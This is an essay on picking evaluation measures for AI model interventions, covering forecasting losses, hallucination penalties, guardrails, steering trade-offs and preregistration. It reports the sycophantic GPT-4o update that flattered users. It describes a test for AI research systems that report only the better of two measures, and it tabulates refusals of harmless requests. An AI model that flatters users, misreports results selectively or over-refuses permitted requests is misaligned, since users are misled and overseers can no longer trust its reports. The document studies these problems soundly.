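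If every unit of error costs the same, the shop should forecast 2. If large misses are disproportionately expensive, a forecast of 4 may be better. If running short by a unit costs three times as much as having one left over, the best forecast is 3.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly a mismatched measure can mislead. Three imaginary forecasters predict a volatile asset's value on 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the values arise and forecasts the true mean for each day, while the other two always give the same number:

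| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist, always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist, always 0.05 | 7.61 | **0.96** | 19.24 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the asset, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error. If the statistician had known that forecasts would be judged on absolute error, the right forecast would have been the median, which is less than half the mean here. The median would have won with a score of 0.86.

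Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the measure in advance or name the statistic they want, such as the mean or the median. Using several measures is fine if the same statistic is best under all of them. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by both squared and percentage errors, but Gneiting calls minimizing both an impossible task.

The best forecast can vary widely with the error measure. For a skewed distribution with a mean of 2, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a best forecast of 2 under squared error, 1.68 under absolute error and 0.69 under MAPE, which favours low forecasts. The best MAPE forecasts also don't add up across products. For two such products with unrelated sales, they total 1.39, but the best MAPE forecast for combined sales is 2.67.

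An intervention can change which statistic a model forecasts without teaching the model anything. If a team retrains the shop's model to minimize absolute instead of squared error, its forecast drops from 4 to 2, which lowers the MAE by 22% but raises the squared error by 19%. Hewamalage and colleagues describe this fault in published comparisons where researchers trained only their own method on absolute error and then ranked all the methods by MAE.

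Some evidence suggests that the choice matters less in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study of how measures rank forecasting methods, found only small discrepancies between them. Gneiting's example is deliberately extreme, with very skewed data and two forecasters who ignore the evidence. But the measures did disagree about the managers' corrections, even with 4,779 forecasts, so it is safer to check whether they agree than to assume they do.

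### What does a wrong answer cost?

Accuracy also treats a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know". Both score 0, so a model can only gain by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) looked at ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

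p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.)

Suppose an intervention makes a model more willing to answer, with these invented results on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
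| Before | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| After | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 25 | −45 |

The intervention raised accuracy by 10 points but lowered the model's score under either penalty. The model gave 10 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones, so the intervention helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 10/25 = 0.4 times the credit for a right one.

A break-even value like this 0.4 is useful because researchers often don't know exactly how much harm a wrong answer does. A reader may not know whether a wrong answer does 2 or 5 times as much harm as a right one does good, but either figure is enough to reject the intervention.

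*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends a similar approach for models that sort cases into two groups, such as sick and healthy. The approach measures regret, which is how much worse the results are when decisions rely on the model instead of the best possible decision rule. Accuracy was still the most common measure at two major conferences in 2024, used in more than half of the papers reviewed.

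### Three uses and their measures

| Use | What an error costs | Measure that should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answering many ordinary requests | About the same each time | Change in the mean number of errors per request |
| Work where a rare failure is severe | Far more for some errors than for others | Rate of severe failures, counted separately |
| Searching over many attempts | Little, if one attempt succeeds | pass@k, for the k the user can run |

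For ordinary requests, the mean should decide as long as the test contains each kind of request about as often as users send it, because the harm from bad responses adds up.

A mean over all errors can hide severe failures. Suppose an intervention cuts ordinary mistakes in 10,000 answers from 500 to 400 but raises dangerous ones from 1 to 3. Total mistakes fall by about a fifth. But if a dangerous mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, total harm more than doubles, from the equivalent of 1,500 ordinary mistakes to 3,400.

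A difference of 3 against 1 could easily be chance. Even if a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be about 0.3%. Researchers therefore need extra test items chosen to provoke the failure, and should report the upper end of the confidence interval as well as the count.

In search, failed attempts waste only computing time, so pass@k is a suitable measure, provided the user can recognize a success. If an intervention raises pass@100 but lowers pass@1, a developer may want to keep the modified model for search and the original for single answers.

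### Combining several outcomes

Most interventions have side effects, so a matching measure for the target isn't enough. Suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, but also some harmless ones (the figures are invented):

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 80% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 3% |
| 2 | 93% | 6% |
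| 3 | 96% | 14% |

A weighted composite subtracts w times the second column from the first. Strength 1 scores highest when w = 2, strength 2 when w = 1, and strength 3 when w = 0.3.

The weight w should reflect both how common each kind of request is and how bad each error is. If harmless requests are 1,000 times as common as harmful ones, and answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the two factors cancel and w is 1.

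A composite always gives an answer, and it lets a large gain make up for a small loss. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the drawbacks, drawing on experience at Spotify. Finding a good composite takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and experimenters may struggle to understand a result that mixes many outcomes.

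Spotify instead requires that at least one success metric improve and that no guardrail metric get worse by more than a set margin. For example, a change meant to increase music listening may have podcast listening as a guardrail. Experimenters have to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. A finding of "no significant loss" isn't enough, because a small test would produce that result almost regardless of how large the loss was.

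Adding guardrails makes it harder for a good change to pass, but no easier for a harmful one, since the metric it harms still has to pass its own test. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has a 33% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore plan larger experiments when there are more guardrails. Raising each chance to 96% guarantees at least an 80% chance of passing all five.

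A limit on how far a measure may drop is often easier to agree on than an exact weight, and it stops a team from accepting a gain that does unacceptable damage elsewhere. Auto Steer, the tool that Sprejer and colleagues tested, changed a 70B model's behaviour but lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points. That would count as an improvement under a composite score with enough weight on behaviour, but a 2-point limit on lost accuracy would rule it out. Sprejer and colleagues also doubt that such methods are ready for applications where losing accuracy is unacceptable.

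A limit can rule out an option over a tiny difference. If the team allows the model to refuse at most 5% of harmless requests, strength 1 is the best choice in the table, but a strength at which the model refused 5.1% would fail however many harmful requests it also refused.

Whether a method meets a set of requirements can also depend on how researchers choose the steering strength. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) required steering methods to control the behaviour, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when the prompt changes. They set the thresholds and one strength per method on separate data, then kept them fixed. In one test, steering raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score for avoiding hallucination from 0.59 to 0.78, but adding a role prompt lowered the steered model's score to 0.67. Retuning the strength for each prompt might have hidden that weakness.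 However, they chose the strength that gave the most control, regardless of side effects, so a method that failed the general abilities requirement might have met it at a lower strength.

The third option is to publish the whole trade-off curve without naming a winner. This suits research, because readers weigh the trade-offs differently. The curve can also show effects that would be missed by testing a single setting. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect, while stronger steering generally did more damage.

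Someone deploying a model has to pick one setting, and a curve can narrow that choice but not settle it. All four strengths in the table are defensible, since each has either more harmful refusals or fewer harmless ones than any other. But a rival vector that refused 90% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones could be ruled out, because it would be worse than strength 2 on both counts, however the two are weighted. It seems best for researchers to publish the curve and for whoever deploys the model to apply a limit to it, then use a composite to choose among the remaining settings.

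None of these rules covers an outcome that nobody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the update anyway. It has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good. This makes the decision rule less precise, but a rule that ignored the testers would have approved the same update again.

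### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

If an intervention does nothing, and each of five unrelated measures is as likely to improve as to worsen, there is a 97% chance that at least one will improve. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore nearly always report an improvement, and may do so in good faith, because each measure is reasonable by itself.

The measure is only one of the choices in designing an experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also lists the prompt, the model, how it picks tokens, the number of retries and the rules for reading its answers. Three options for each of these six choices would give 729 versions of the same experiment.

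*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) shows how much such choices can matter. It reanalysed a study of code review in 3,072 defensible ways, and only six matched the original results on all four outcomes. The other 3,066 did not necessarily contradict the study, because an analysis failed to match if it left even one finding unconfirmed. Opposite results were rare for two of the outcomes.

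As a safeguard, researchers can write down the outcome, baseline, items, effect measure, averaging method and limit on side effects before running the test. If the plan turns out to be flawed, for example because the scoring software misses correct answers in an unexpected format, they should fix the problem, but also report the planned result and explain what they changed.

The other safeguard is to report every defensible measure, as Yang and colleagues did with their million sets of weights. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) defines selective reporting as failing to disclose all the combinations a researcher considered. A full list prevents that, though someone still has to decide what belongs on it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that researchers can be selective in this decision too, by justifying their choice of "reasonable" analyses afterwards.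 A long list can also make it harder to notice the one measure that matches the real consequences.

The two safeguards work well together. The measure fixed in advance decides, and the others show how much the conclusion depends on it.

AI systems that do research could be selective in the same way. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test for this. The test gives a system two valid accuracy measures, adds data noise that mainly affects one of them, and checks whether the system reports only the better result.

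### A worked report

Suppose a team fine-tunes a customer support model and compares it with the unchanged model on ten questions. Before the test, the team decides that the share of right answers will determine whether to release the new model, and that answers may become at most 30 words longer on average. The results are invented:

| Question | Before | After | Change | Words before | Words after |
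|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | +1 | 80 | 110 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 0 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | +1 | 120 | 150 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | −1 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | Right | Right | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 150 | 160 |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | +1 | 100 | 140 |
| 8 | Right | Right | 0 | 50 | 65 |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | +1 | 110 | 130 |
| 10 | Right | Right | 0 | 70 | 95 |

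- **Difference:** accuracy rises from 5/10 to 8/10, or by 30 percentage points.
- **Relative error:** 2 wrong answers divided by 5 is 0.4, a reduction of 60%.
- **Fixed and broken:** the model fixed four answers and broke one, so the change pays off unless a broken answer costs more than four times what a fixed one gains.
- **Paired interval:** the changes have a standard deviation of 0.675, so the standard error is 0.675/√10 = 0.213. With ten items, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives 30 ± 48 points.
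- **Side effect:** answers grew by 22 words on average, with a 95% interval of 14 to 30.

A 60% reduction in errors sounds impressive, but the interval includes a large loss as well as a large gain. The exact sign test agrees, with a p-value of 0.375 for four fixes and one break. The evidence for the side effect is much stronger, because every answer got longer. The numbers justify this report:

> On ten questions, the fine-tuned model gave eight right answers and the unchanged model five, with four answers fixed and one broken (relative error 0.4). The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −18 to +78 percentage points, so this test can't show whether fine-tuning helped. Answers became 22 words longer on average (95% interval 14 to 30), which is within the limit of 30 set in advance.

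The team shouldn't release or abandon the model on this evidence. If about half of the answers keep changing, the team would need roughly 380 questions to detect a true gain of 10 points with 80% power.
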